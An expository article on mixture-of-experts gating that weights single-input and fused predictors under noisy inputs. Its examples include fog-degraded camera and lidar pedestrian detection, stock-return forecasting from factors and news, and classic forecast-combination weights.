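# Whether Mixing Single-Input Predictors with Their Fusion Helps AI Systems When One Input Is Noisy

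## What it means to mix single-channel predictors with their fusion

Multimodal machine learning systems use several kinds of input at once. A medical model may use a scan and a patient's records, and a trading model may use company figures and news. These systems combine inputs because each carries information the others lack, but input quality varies, so an input that improves one prediction can worsen the next. One remedy is to keep a predictor that uses a single input, add another that uses all of them, and train a small extra component to set how much weight each predictor gets in each case.

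A car may carry a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected pulses. Fog harms the two sensors in different ways. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated the physics for a driving dataset. Fog reduces the contrast of the camera image, most of all for distant objects. It also weakens each laser pulse in both directions, and when the light scattered by droplets is brighter than the reflection from a real object, the scanner records a false point closer to the car. In the simulated dense fog, with visibility of about 50 metres, almost nothing came back to the scanner from beyond 36 metres.

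Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, measured how this affects pedestrian detection. They added synthetic fog to real street scenes and ran two off-the-shelf detectors, one per sensor, that had been trained only on clear-weather data. They then combined the detectors' scores, either by a fixed rule or by one that adjusts each sensor's contribution to the conditions. They measured performance by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

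| Visibility | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Fixed combination | Adjusted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

In the thickest fog the lidar detector lost more than half its score, but the fixed combination still beat the camera alone, so the lidar was worth keeping on. The fixed rule could not adjust for the lidar's smaller contribution, and its lead over the camera fell from 0.16 in clear air to 0.06, while the adjusted rule kept a lead of 0.13. The adjusted rule had been trained on the same three densities of simulated fog used in the test, so the result shows what weighting can do about a fault the designers foresaw.

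### Experts, gate and mixture

A *channel*, which researchers usually call a "modality", is one kind of input, such as text, audio, camera images or a model's internal activations. A *single-channel predictor* uses only one channel, like either of the two detectors above. A *fusion predictor* turns each channel into a list of numbers, merges the lists into a joint representation, and predicts from that. Venkatachalam and colleagues did not use a fusion predictor, since they merged only the final scores of separate detectors.

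An *expert* is any one of the predictors that a system weighs or chooses between. The *gate*, also called a router, is the learned part that takes in the case at hand and sets the experts' weights. The *mixture* is the weighted sum of their predictions. With $o_i$ for the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ for its weight, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i p_i\, o_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

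where the $s_i$ are scores that the gate computes from the input. The formula on the right is the softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to one. A *plain average*, by contrast, gives every predictor the same weight in every case.

Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres away. The predictor for the clean channel outputs 9, and the fusion predictor outputs 5 because false laser points near the car pull its estimate down. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, an error of 3 metres. If the gate's score for the clean channel is about 2.2 higher than its score for the fusion predictor, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, an error of 1.4 metres.

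The mixture cannot reach 10 with any choice of weights, because it always lies between the outputs of its experts. *Exploring the Synergy of Quantitative Factors and Newsflow Representations* (Guo and Hauptmann, 2025), a study of stock returns with two such experts, gives a formula for the best single-channel weight in a single case. The weight is the true value minus the fusion output, divided by the single-channel output minus the fusion output, and limited to the range 0 to 1. Here the division gives 5/4, so the best weight for the clean channel is 1 and the best available answer is 9. Mixing beats picking the better expert only when the two err on opposite sides of the true value. If the fusion predictor had output 12 instead, for example, the best weight would have been 2/3 and the mixture exactly 10.

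That condition is harder to meet than it looks. The fusion predictor also uses the clean channel, so its errors partly follow those of the single-channel predictor. If two predictors have independent errors with zero mean and equal variance, averaging their predictions halves the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only a tenth. The rule of Venkatachalam and colleagues multiplies the evidence from the two sensors, assuming that their scores are independent given the conditions and whether a pedestrian is present. That assumption is a reasonable approximation for separate camera and lidar detectors, but the rule would count the camera evidence twice if it were applied to a camera detector and a camera-lidar fusion.

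The choice of single-channel predictors also determines which channel failures the mixture can handle. Guo and Hauptmann keep a separate predictor for company figures but none for news, because news is often irrelevant. If the figures were bad, both that predictor and the fusion would use them, so no weighting of the two could help. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) describes a driving system with one predictor for the camera, one for the lidar and one for both, so a usable predictor remains if either sensor fails.

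### What the experts learn from

The architecture dates from 1991 and from Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Their experts all received the same input. They wanted the experts to divide a task among themselves during training, since a single network that learns several subtasks at once suffers interference between them. Their main point concerned the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Earlier systems had used the error of the blended output, with $y$ for the true value:

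$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big(y - \sum_i p_i\, o_i\Big)^2$$

This loss trains each expert to cancel the error left by the others. In the example with equal weights, the blend is 3 too low, so training pushes both outputs up, and it keeps pushing the clean channel's predictor up past the correct value of 10. If the fusion predictor stayed at 5, the loss would reach zero only when the clean predictor output 15. If the clean predictor still output 15 on a clear day, when the fusion predictor correctly outputs 10, the blend would be 12.5. In real training the gate and the fusion predictor change too, so the effect is less extreme but in the same direction. Hinton draws the same situation in his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts* and adds that training for cooperation "can overfit badly".

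Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert separately with the true value:

$$E_{\text{own}} = \sum_i p_i\,(y - o_i)^2$$

Now every expert's target is 10, whatever the others output. A change in one expert can still alter the others' weights through the gate, but it never reverses the direction in which training corrects them. The gate learns to give more weight to any expert whose squared error is below the weighted average. In the example, the squared errors are 1 and 25 and the average is 13, so weight moves to the clean channel.

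They obtained better results with a variant that treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve and measures how probable the true value was under the weighted set of curves:

$$E_{\text{log}} = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(y - o_i)^2}$$

The correction to expert $i$ is then its own error $(y - o_i)$ multiplied by

$$h_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(y - o_i)^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(y - o_j)^2}}$$

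This is the posterior weight, the share of credit assigned to an expert once the true value is known. With equal gate weights, the clean predictor's share in the example is 0.999994. Under $E_{\text{own}}$ the fusion predictor, being five times as far off, would receive five times the correction, but under $E_{\text{log}}$ it receives almost none, and the clean predictor does nearly all the learning on this case. The shares depend strongly on the width of the bell curve, which Jacobs and Jordan's *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* makes adjustable. With a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, they would be about 0.68 and 0.32.

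This concentration is the purpose of the method when experts start out alike, but it harms a fusion predictor, which will not learn to handle fog if it gets no correction on foggy cases. *Joint training*, in which the experts and gate learn together from the error of the blended prediction, instead ties each expert to the others' mistakes. *Separate training* avoids both problems by training every expert on its own error over all cases and teaching the gate which expert to favor.

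Jacobs and Jordan also derive how the gate learns. Training changes each expert's score in proportion to $h_i - p_i$, which moves the gate's weights towards the posterior weights. Computing $h_i$ requires the true value, which is unavailable when the system is in use. The gate must then estimate from the input alone which expert will best match the true value, and it can succeed only if the input contains some information about this.

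In an early experiment, Jacobs and colleagues tested mixtures of four and eight very simple experts on telling apart four vowels, using two resonance frequencies of the voice. They trained on 50 speakers and tested on 25 others. The mixtures and the ordinary networks all classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures learned faster, taking about 1,100 passes through the data against 2,200 or more for the ordinary networks. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of practically zero. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) used ten vowels and varied the gate's input. When the gate received only the two frequencies, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of the vowels of new speakers. When the gate instead received the speaker's category (man, woman or child) and frequency range, while the experts still had only the two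 frequencies, the error was 6.2%. A single network given all the same information had an error of 16.1%. Part of the improvement came from training the mixture in stages, but the result suggests that choosing the gate's input deserves as much care as choosing the experts.

### Expert layers inside language models

Most current writing on "mixture of experts" describes a different method that uses the same formula. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) explains that in many large language models, a layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of experts, which are small sub-networks within that layer. Each expert's output adjusts the model's internal representation and is not a complete prediction. A router picks a few experts to run for each token (a word or piece of a word), which lets the model grow without a matching growth in computation. The router is typically a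 linear projection, according to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives the size of the expert pool as 128 in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi K2.

Nobody assigns these experts a channel or a subject, so researchers have studied what they end up doing. Herbst and colleagues found that they perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the individual neurons most important for one domain, such as medicine or code, sit in experts that serve other domains too. The survey *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes intermediate designs, whose layers reserve some sub-networks for image tokens and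 others for text.

In a mixture of complete predictors, the clean channel's predictor never receives the noisy channel, so noise cannot change its output. The sparse layers lack this guarantee. Noise can still harm the mixture's overall prediction, because the gate usually takes in every channel and a corrupted input can shift the weights it assigns to the predictors.

### Five ways a channel can be bad

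Zheng and colleagues distinguish between whether a channel is present and whether it is useful, since a channel that is present may still be unreliable or weak for a particular example. Dividing these cases further helps when designing a gate, because the gate needs different information in each.

The simplest fault is a *missing* channel, as when a cable comes loose or no news about a company appears that week. The system can record this as a yes-or-no flag, which is all the gate needs. But the line between a missing channel and a working one isn't always clear. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset, reports that conventional processing of the laser signal discards most returns from objects in dense fog, so a pedestrian can be missing from the data even when the scanner is working.

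A *visibly degraded* channel shows signs of the problem, such as low contrast, static or sparse laser points. To use these signs, the gate needs some measure of quality and enough examples to learn how quality relates to error. Venkatachalam and colleagues use a small image network that reduces the patch of the photograph around each possible pedestrian to one number. In their example of a cyclist at several fog levels, the number rises as the fog thickens. Scoring each patch separately accounts for the same fog obscuring a distant person more than a near one. But the network judges conditions only from the camera image. Dirt on the lidar's cover would leave the photograph sharp, so the only sign of the problem would be the lidar detector's own score.

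Measures of quality don't help when a channel is *irrelevant*. A news article can be complete and well written but have no bearing on next month's share price. The gate has to learn from past outcomes which content accompanied better predictions, or use an indirect sign of relevance. *Adaptive Evidence Weighting for Audio-Spatiotemporal Fusion* (Ovanger, Harris and Keitt, 2026) uses such a sign to identify birds from sound recordings plus place and date. The gate's inputs include how confident each predictor is and how evenly it spreads its probability over the species. When place and date leave many species equally likely, the gate can reduce their weight to nearly zero and rely on the audio. On a benchmark of 264 species, the audio classifier alone reached an accuracy of 0.806. Adding place and date with a fixed weight raised it to 0.808, and the gate raised it to 0.826, so nearly all the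 benefit came from weighting case by case. However, the method detects irrelevance only when it makes a predictor uncertain, so it would miss a predictor that is confident about irrelevant content.

A channel may also be *degraded in a way never seen in training*. The input may contain plenty of evidence, but the gate has not learned to interpret it. The gate would need a measure of how far the input lies from the training data. Panwar and colleagues show how little a predictor's output can reveal. Their camera detector, trained on clear images, lost 19% of its score in light fog and 61% in dense fog. In dense fog, the share of vehicles it found fell from 62% to 25%, while the share of its detections that were correct fell only from 81% to 69%. It missed far more vehicles than it falsely reported. Since about a fifth of the front-camera frames contain no annotated vehicle, a gate that relied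 only on the detector's output could easily mistake a failure for an empty road. The foggy images still contained most of the information, since the same kind of detector trained on dense fog scored 0.647, compared with 0.692 for the original in clear weather.

Finally, someone who controls a channel can make it misleading on purpose. They can forge every sign mentioned so far by making the input complete, sharp, apparently relevant and similar to the training data. The gate would then have to detect a contradiction with a channel that person doesn't control, and a contradiction shows only that one of the two is wrong. A designer who knows which channels outsiders can write to may do better to limit their influence in advance. Ovanger and colleagues cap the weight of place and date for a related reason, to keep confident errors from overwhelming the audio. But training sets the cap and may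 raise it as far as 10, which would multiply the log-probabilities from place and date by ten. In a weighted sum of plain numbers, the designer has to bound the expert's output as well, even if the cap on its weight is low. With a weight of 0.1, a fusion output of 5 in the earlier example pulls the mixture down from 9 to 8.6, but a forged output of −100 would pull it down to −1.9.

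## Predicting stock returns from company figures and news

Much financial news has no bearing on next month's share price, and some of it repeats what a company's accounts already show. In October 2025, Guo and Hauptmann examined how a model that predicts stock returns can use news without depending on it. They mixed two experts, and in all three markets they studied, the mixture did better when the experts and the gate that weights them had separate training objectives.

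The first input is a list of about 200 *factors*, numbers that describe a company and its stock, such as valuation, growth, size, risk and recent price momentum. The second is headlines about the company from the past week, or from the past month in emerging markets, where coverage is thinner. DeBERTa, a language model that encodes text but does not generate it, turns the headlines into a list of numbers. The system then predicts the stock's return over the next month. The datasets cover North America (830 stocks), emerging markets (1,090) and Europe (370). The training and validation data span 2003 to 2022, and the test data span 2023 and 2024, with no retraining during the test period. Every example contains at least one headline and some contain nearly a hundred, so the experiments cover news of varying usefulness but not missing news.

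The test years matter because a language model's training data may include what happened. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the stock had risen or fallen. For the day after Kodak announced a large government loan in July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Its tendency to name a direction dropped almost to zero for dates after its training data ended in December 2023. A backtest on earlier dates can therefore measure recall rather than forecasting ability. DeBERTa dates from around 2022, so starting the test in 2023 was a sound choice, though it left only two years of data.

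Guo and Hauptmann judged the predictions mainly through simulated portfolios. Each month they ranked the stocks by predicted return and split them into ten groups. A *long-only* portfolio holds the top group. A *long-short* portfolio also bets against the bottom group by selling borrowed shares, so it gains when the top group outperforms the bottom one. The *Sharpe ratio* is a portfolio's average return, usually after subtracting the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, both expressed per year. They also reported the *information coefficient*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for guesswork. The values were tiny, at 0.018 for factors alone in North America and 0.031 for the best fusion model.

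### How fusion can dilute a good channel

The study compares three ways to build the joint representation. *Combination* compresses the list of news numbers to half its length, appends it to the factors, and uses a network layer to learn arbitrary mixtures of the whole list. *Summation* converts each channel into a list of the same length and adds the two lists. *Attention* does the same but multiplies each list by a weight before adding them. The network sets the two weights, which add up to one, separately for each stock and month.

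All three methods predict from a single merged representation, where noise from one input can easily spoil a weak signal from another. For example, if returns are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a well-calibrated prediction from the factors with a standard deviation of 0.03 also has a correlation of 0.03 with returns. If the fusion adds an equally large component that reflects chance patterns in old headlines, the correlation falls to 0.03/√2, or about 0.021. The prediction loses nearly a third of its ranking ability, although the factors are as informative as before. A network could in principle learn to ignore useless headlines, but when the real signal explains about a thousandth of the variation in returns, it is hard to distinguish from chance in the training data.

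Attention can give news less weight case by case, but it had the lowest long-short Sharpe ratio of the three methods in every market, while simple combination had the highest. Guo and Hauptmann suspect that forcing factors and news into a shared space destroys information specific to each, but they don't establish the cause. Adjustable weights inside a fusion network therefore don't seem to replace a separate factors predictor.

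The best evidence for dilution comes from emerging markets, where the long-short portfolio earned 42% a year with factors alone and 32% with the best fusion model. The North American evidence is less consistent. In the study's opening illustration, fusion does worse than factors in the long-short portfolio, but in the full results for the same market it does better, at 28% against 22%.

Guo and Hauptmann also examined the headlines' topics. In the North American months when fusion lagged, the news was mostly about earnings, sales and analysts' ratings, which the factors already reflect. Fusion did better when the headlines covered matters such as brand partnerships and completed trials. They identified these themes from a handful of months after seeing the returns, so the pattern is only suggestive, but later work makes the mechanism more plausible. Didisheim (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing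 of News*, found that a stock's characteristics predict much of the content of its news. Removing that predictable part more than doubled the ability of news to predict monthly returns. Much of the information a fusion model gets from headlines may therefore repeat what is in the factors, with more noise.

### Two experts, neither of them for news alone

One expert in the mixture uses only the factors, and the other applies the combination method to both factors and news. The mixture predicts $pf + (1-p)u$, where $f$ is the factors-only prediction, $u$ is the fusion prediction and $p$ is the weight on $f$.

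The gate is a single network layer that takes in both the factors and the encoded headlines. Because no expert uses news alone, the gate only has to determine whether adding the headlines improves on the factors for a given stock in a given month.

A news-only expert had little to contribute because its stock rankings were useless. Its information coefficient was about zero in North America and Europe and −0.015 in emerging markets. Yet the news-only model had the lowest average percentage error of any model in all three markets. A model can achieve that by predicting returns close to zero for every stock, which is rarely far wrong but doesn't help in choosing between stocks. The expert might even have done harm, because a gate that favors small errors could easily give it a large weight.

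The case for leaving out the news-only model is weaker when the language model is trained further on the task. When Guo and Hauptmann fine-tuned DeBERTa on stock returns, the news-only model's long-short Sharpe ratio rose from 0.18 to 1.52 in North America and from −1.57 to 0.87 in emerging markets, but fell from 0.21 to 0.03 in Europe. They did not test a mixture with three experts.

### Training the experts and the gate separately

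Separate training replaces the single loss on the mixture's prediction with three calculations on every batch of examples.

1. Each expert makes its prediction, and training corrects it by its own squared error, $(r-f)^2$ or $(r-u)^2$, where $r$ is the actual return. The other expert's prediction plays no part.
2. The two errors yield a target for the gate. The target weight on factors is

$$t = \frac{e^{-(r-f)^2/\tau}}{e^{-(r-f)^2/\tau} + e^{-(r-u)^2/\tau}}$$

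   This is a softmax of the negative squared errors. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a given difference in error favours the better expert. Up to the choice of $\tau$, $t$ is the posterior weight of 1991 with equal prior weights.
3. Training moves the gate's weight $p$ towards $t$ by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

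$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t) = p\log\frac{p}{t} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-t}$$

The gate's loss treats the experts' current predictions as fixed, so it does not update the experts. All three steps run together from the start of training, and the targets become more reliable as the experts improve. After training, only the gate's own estimate $p$ remains.

The same inputs can precede many different returns, so the gate cannot match every target. What it learns instead follows from averaging the divergence over the possible returns and setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero:

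$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(r-u)^2-(r-f)^2 \mid x\big]}{\tau}$$

Here $x$ stands for the inputs. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the weight on factors, which is zero when the weight is one half. So an ideal gate's log-odds equal the expected difference between the experts' squared errors, divided by the temperature.

Suppose the factors expert predicts a return of 2%, the fusion expert predicts 0%, and the stock is equally likely to gain or lose 10%. After a gain, the squared errors are 64 for the factors expert and 100 for the fusion expert, so with $\tau = 20$ the target weight on the factors expert is 0.86. After a loss, the squared errors are 144 and 100, and the target weight is 0.10. The target varies greatly with the outcome, but the fusion expert's squared error minus the factors expert's is −4 on average. Dividing by $\tau$ gives ideal log-odds of −0.2 and a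 weight of 0.45, which slightly favors the fusion expert, whose prediction equals the true expected return.

The choice of divergence affects how the gate responds to extreme returns. *GS-Fuse* (Zhang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same target in a model of how stock indices and Treasury yields respond to economic announcements. One of its predictors uses past prices, and the other uses past prices plus the text of the announcement. *GS-Fuse* fits the gate by squared error, so the gate learns the average of the target weights, 0.48 in the example, and no single outcome can contribute more than a weight of 1. Under the KL divergence, each outcome contributes a difference in squared error, which has no upper limit. If the stock doubles in one month out of a hundred, that month alone adds 0.198 to the average log-odds and cancels almost all of the preference for fusion. In a small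 sample, a few such months could dominate what the gate learns.

The formula also shows how hard the gate's task is. Write $\mu$ for the expected return given the inputs. The unpredictable part of the return cancels out of the difference in errors, and the log-odds become

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{(\mu-u)^2-(\mu-f)^2}{\tau}$$

Since $f$ and $u$ are known, a gate that got the log-odds exactly right whenever the two differ would give us $\mu$, the best possible forecast, and the experts would be unnecessary. A real gate is useful only if it is easier to learn which expert tends to err more on a certain kind of stock than to learn the return. When the two predictions are close together, the log-odds approach zero whatever $\mu$ is, so the mixture behaves much like a plain average.

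### What the two propositions establish

Joint training gave slow and unstable error curves for both experts, and Guo and Hauptmann offer a mathematical explanation. Training corrects an expert along a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples, so the correction fluctuates from batch to batch. Let $\zeta$ be the error of the blended prediction multiplied by the sensitivity of the expert's output to its parameters. In joint training the gradient also contains the expert's weight $p$. Their Proposition 1 states that its variance is

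$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{joint}} = 4\,\mathbb{E}[p]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\zeta) + 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\zeta\|^2\big]\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

whereas an expert trained alone has a variance of $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\zeta)$. The second term is new. It comes from fluctuations in the gate's weight, which the size of $\zeta$ amplifies.

The proof assumes that $p$ and $\zeta$ are independent, and the comparison assumes that $\zeta$ is about the same in both kinds of training. Suppose both assumptions hold and the weight has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. Suppose also that the mean of $\zeta$ has a squared length of 1 and its variance is 100, so that noise dominates, as it does with stock returns. Then $\mathbb{E}[\|\zeta\|^2]$ is 101, and the numbers are as follows.

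| | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the gradient | 4 × 100 = 400 | 100 + 16.16 ≈ 116 |
| Squared length of the mean gradient | 4 | 1 |
| Variance relative to the mean gradient | 100 | about 116 |

The absolute variance falls by more than two thirds because a weight below one shrinks every correction. Guo and Hauptmann cite a standard bound under which lower gradient variance means faster convergence, which implies that joint training should have the advantage in this example. Joint training looks worse only when one compares the noise with the average correction, which shrinks even more than the noise does. The 16% penalty in the example is too small to explain a severe failure by itself.

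The relative noise can be much larger for an expert that the gate seldom uses. It grows by a factor of about 1 + (s/m)², where m is the mean of the expert's weight and s is its standard deviation. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the relative noise rises from 100 to 504. The proposition gives a reason why such an expert may struggle to improve.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the same inputs determine both the weight and the error, and the blended error also depends on the weight. Guo and Hauptmann acknowledge that $\zeta$ may differ between the two kinds of training, and they emphasize the coupling between gate and experts rather than the absolute variance. Their formula also leaves out the fact that the blended loss tends to make each expert cancel the other's error, which reducing noise would not correct.

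A later finance study supports the observation that joint training can be unstable, but complicates the explanation. *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (Ye and Borde, 2026) predicted the size of price swings for 1,027 US stocks, training each model from 30 random starting points. A run counted as collapsed if its average error exceeded a fixed threshold, on a measure that becomes very large when a model predicts almost no volatility. A collapsed run therefore had poor forecasts, but its gate did not necessarily favour a single expert. The jointly trained mixture collapsed in 24 of the 30 runs. A design that first trained a base network, froze it, and then learned small gated corrections never collapsed.

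That design also started its corrections at zero and penalised large ones, so freezing the base may not fully explain its stability. Instability can also occur without a gate. When Ye and Borde gave a single ordinary network two extra inputs describing market conditions, all 30 runs collapsed, compared with 3 of 30 without those inputs. The unstable mixture still ranked stocks almost as well as the stable one, with an information coefficient of 0.541 compared with 0.547.

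Proposition 2 correctly states that the mixture's expected squared error is never higher than the better expert's if each case uses its best weight on factors, which is $(r-u)/(f-u)$ limited to the range from 0 to 1. But this formula uses the actual return, so the guarantee doesn't cover a gate that has to choose the weight in advance. Suppose returns are +3% or −3% with equal probability and nothing predicts which. One expert always predicts +1% and the other −1%, so each has an average squared error of 10. Choosing the best weight after seeing the outcome cuts the error to 4, even though neither expert's prediction has any predictive value. Without hindsight, the lowest possible error is 9, which the plain average achieves by predicting zero. A gate that always picked the wrong expert would have an error of 16, worse than either expert alone.

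Its more useful second half shows that the target weight $t$ exceeds one half exactly when the best weight does, so the gate's training signal at least gives the correct expert more weight in each past case.

### Results in three markets

The following are the long-short Sharpe ratios for 2023 and 2024 without fine-tuning. Combination was the best fusion method in every market.

| | North America | Emerging markets | Europe |
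|---|---|---|---|
| Factors alone | 1.26 | 2.96 | 1.46 |
| News alone | 0.18 | −1.57 | 0.21 |
| Best fusion | 1.64 | 2.21 | 1.70 |
| Mixture, joint training | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| Mixture, separate training | 1.78 | 2.93 | 1.70 |

The separately trained mixture stays close to the best alternative in every region but never clearly beats it. It leads by 0.14 in North America, trails factors by 0.03 in emerging markets and ties with fusion in Europe, where fusion earned slightly more (32.5% a year against 30.4%). Its advantage is that it is a safer choice for an investor who must pick a method in advance. An investor who chose factors would have given up 0.52 in North America, and one who chose fusion would have given up 0.75 in emerging markets, while one who chose the mixture would have given up at most 0.03 in any region.

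Joint training removed that advantage. In emerging markets the jointly trained mixture scored 1.53, although its factors expert had the same design as the model that scored 2.96 on its own. If that expert had learned as well as the model trained alone, a gate that gave it all the weight would have scored almost twice as high. According to Guo and Hauptmann, both experts in their North American illustration were weaker after joint training than the same models trained alone, while separate training preserved their quality.

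The mixture did less well in the long-only portfolios. It had the highest Sharpe ratio of any model in emerging markets, at 0.94, but it scored below fusion in North America (0.92 against 1.00) and Europe (1.39 against 1.54). Its strength in North America came from the stocks it ranked lowest, which lost money on average, so betting against them was profitable. The stocks fusion ranked lowest still gained.

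Fine-tuning DeBERTa changes the ranking slightly. The mixture's long-short ratios become 1.79, 3.03 and 1.73, and the best fusion model's become 1.63, 2.28 and 1.85. The mixture now slightly outperforms factors in emerging markets but falls behind fusion in Europe.

### How much two years of returns can settle

Two years of returns give only a rough estimate of a Sharpe ratio, with a standard error of about 0.7 or 0.8 even if returns are independent over time. The difference between two similar portfolios can be estimated more precisely, but its standard error would exceed 0.2 even if their returns had a correlation of 0.95. The mixture's lead of 0.14 over fusion in North America is well within that error. The difference of 1.40 between separate and joint training in emerging markets is much harder to attribute to chance, and the same training method did better in all three markets.

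Two years may also be too short to be representative. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, advise testing over at least one full market cycle, because a strategy may work only when the market is rising or only when it is falling. They also warn about trading costs. In their example, a strategy that gains 0.3% a day returns about 113% in a year, but only 65% if trading costs 0.1% a day. Guo and Hauptmann limit these costs by trading only monthly, but their markets include small companies whose shares are costly to trade, and the backtest they describe does not deduct trading costs.

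They don't report how much their results vary between random seeds, which set the starting point of training. Ye and Borde found that the information coefficient of an ordinary network varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.003. That was on a different task with a much stronger signal, but the gap between fusion and mixture in North America (0.031 against 0.027) is about as small as that variation.

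A more important omission is a plain average of the two experts, which is often hard to beat in economic forecasting. The published returns allow a rough estimate of how a similar strategy, with half the money in the factors portfolio and half in the fusion portfolio, would have done. They imply that the two portfolios were about equally volatile in each market. If their returns had a correlation of 0.6, the Sharpe ratios would have been about 1.62, 2.89 and 1.77, compared with 1.78, 2.93 and 1.70 for the mixture. With a correlation of 0.8, they would have been 1.53, 2.72 and 1.67. The actual correlation is unknown, and splitting money between portfolios is not quite the same as averaging predictions. Still, much of the mixture's steadiness could come from holding two well-trained experts, with the gate adding little.

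Guo and Hauptmann offer some direct evidence that the gate works. In a selection of test cases they plot, the expert with the larger error generally received the smaller weight. However, they never vary the quality of the news themselves. The noise differs between markets, but so do the companies, the amount of coverage and how quickly prices absorb information. An experiment could swap the headlines of a growing share of companies and measure whether the gate shifts weight towards the factors and how much accuracy falls. Without such an experiment, the reduced dependence on news is only inferred from three markets, and it is unclear whether the gate detects irrelevant headlines or has only learned which kinds of stock are better predicted from the factors.

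### Later designs

Nobody appears to have replicated the study, and its commercial news data would make an exact replication difficult. Related designs have followed, differing mainly in how they determine when to rely on the news.

*LENS* (2026) is designed to rely more on fixed prior knowledge about a stock when there is little news coverage, and more on a news-driven representation when there is a lot. Its gate computes a score for each representation alone, then adds a correction based on both. LENS blends the representations before making a prediction, so it has no forecast from either one alone to fall back on.

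Guo and Hauptmann suggested giving their gate information about the state of the market, and the volatility study by Ye and Borde tested a similar idea. Supplying market conditions only to the gate raised the information coefficient by a negligible amount, from 0.5466 to 0.5469. Supplying them directly to a large single network lowered it from 0.5421 to 0.5378, so the gate was the safer place for them.

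*RICE-ALPHA* (Liu, Liu and Hu, 2026) adds a correction of limited size to a base forecast instead of choosing between experts. The correction depends on what kinds of event have usually followed news like the company's current news, and how stocks moved afterwards. On Nasdaq-100 stocks, the base forecast had an information coefficient of 0.0191, and adding the correction directly raised it to 0.0260. Weighting the correction by how reliable similar patterns had been raised it to 0.0326, and also removing the part that overlapped with the base forecast raised it to 0.0350. Removing the overlap without the reliability weights gave only 0.0208, so in this system the weighting mattered more than removing the overlap.

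The reliability weights come from a fixed formula applied to past outcomes, not from a trained gate. The base forecast also uses the news, so the system has no predictor that works without it. The test ran from January 2024 to March 2026 and deducted trading costs. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their language models may have been trained on text written after the dates they were forecasting. The earlier study avoided this problem by starting in 2023.

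## Combining economic forecasts with learned weights or a plain average

Economists were weighting predictors long before neural networks had gates. A central bank, for example, may need to combine several models' forecasts of next year's inflation into a single number. The usual benchmark for a weighting scheme in this field is a plain average of the same forecasts, which the finance study did not include. Many schemes fail to beat this average. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson, who were forecasting output growth in seven developed countries, named this the *forecast combination puzzle*. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) quote their definition, the repeated finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods".

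### The best weight for two forecasts

The classic "optimal" weight comes from John Bates and Clive Granger, who published it in 1969. Take two forecasts that are right on average, and let their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the forecasts get weights $w$ and $1-w$, the error of the combination has the variance

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

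Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5 and the correlation is 0.6. The numerator is 2.25 − 0.9 = 1.35 and the denominator is 1 + 2.25 − 1.8 = 1.45, so the better forecast gets a weight of 0.93. The table also shows what happens if the worse forecast's standard deviation rises to 3.

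| | Deviations 1 and 1.5 | Deviations 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weight on the better forecast | 0.93 | 1.125 |
| Error variance, optimal weight | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Error variance, better forecast alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error variance, plain average | 1.26 | 3.40 |

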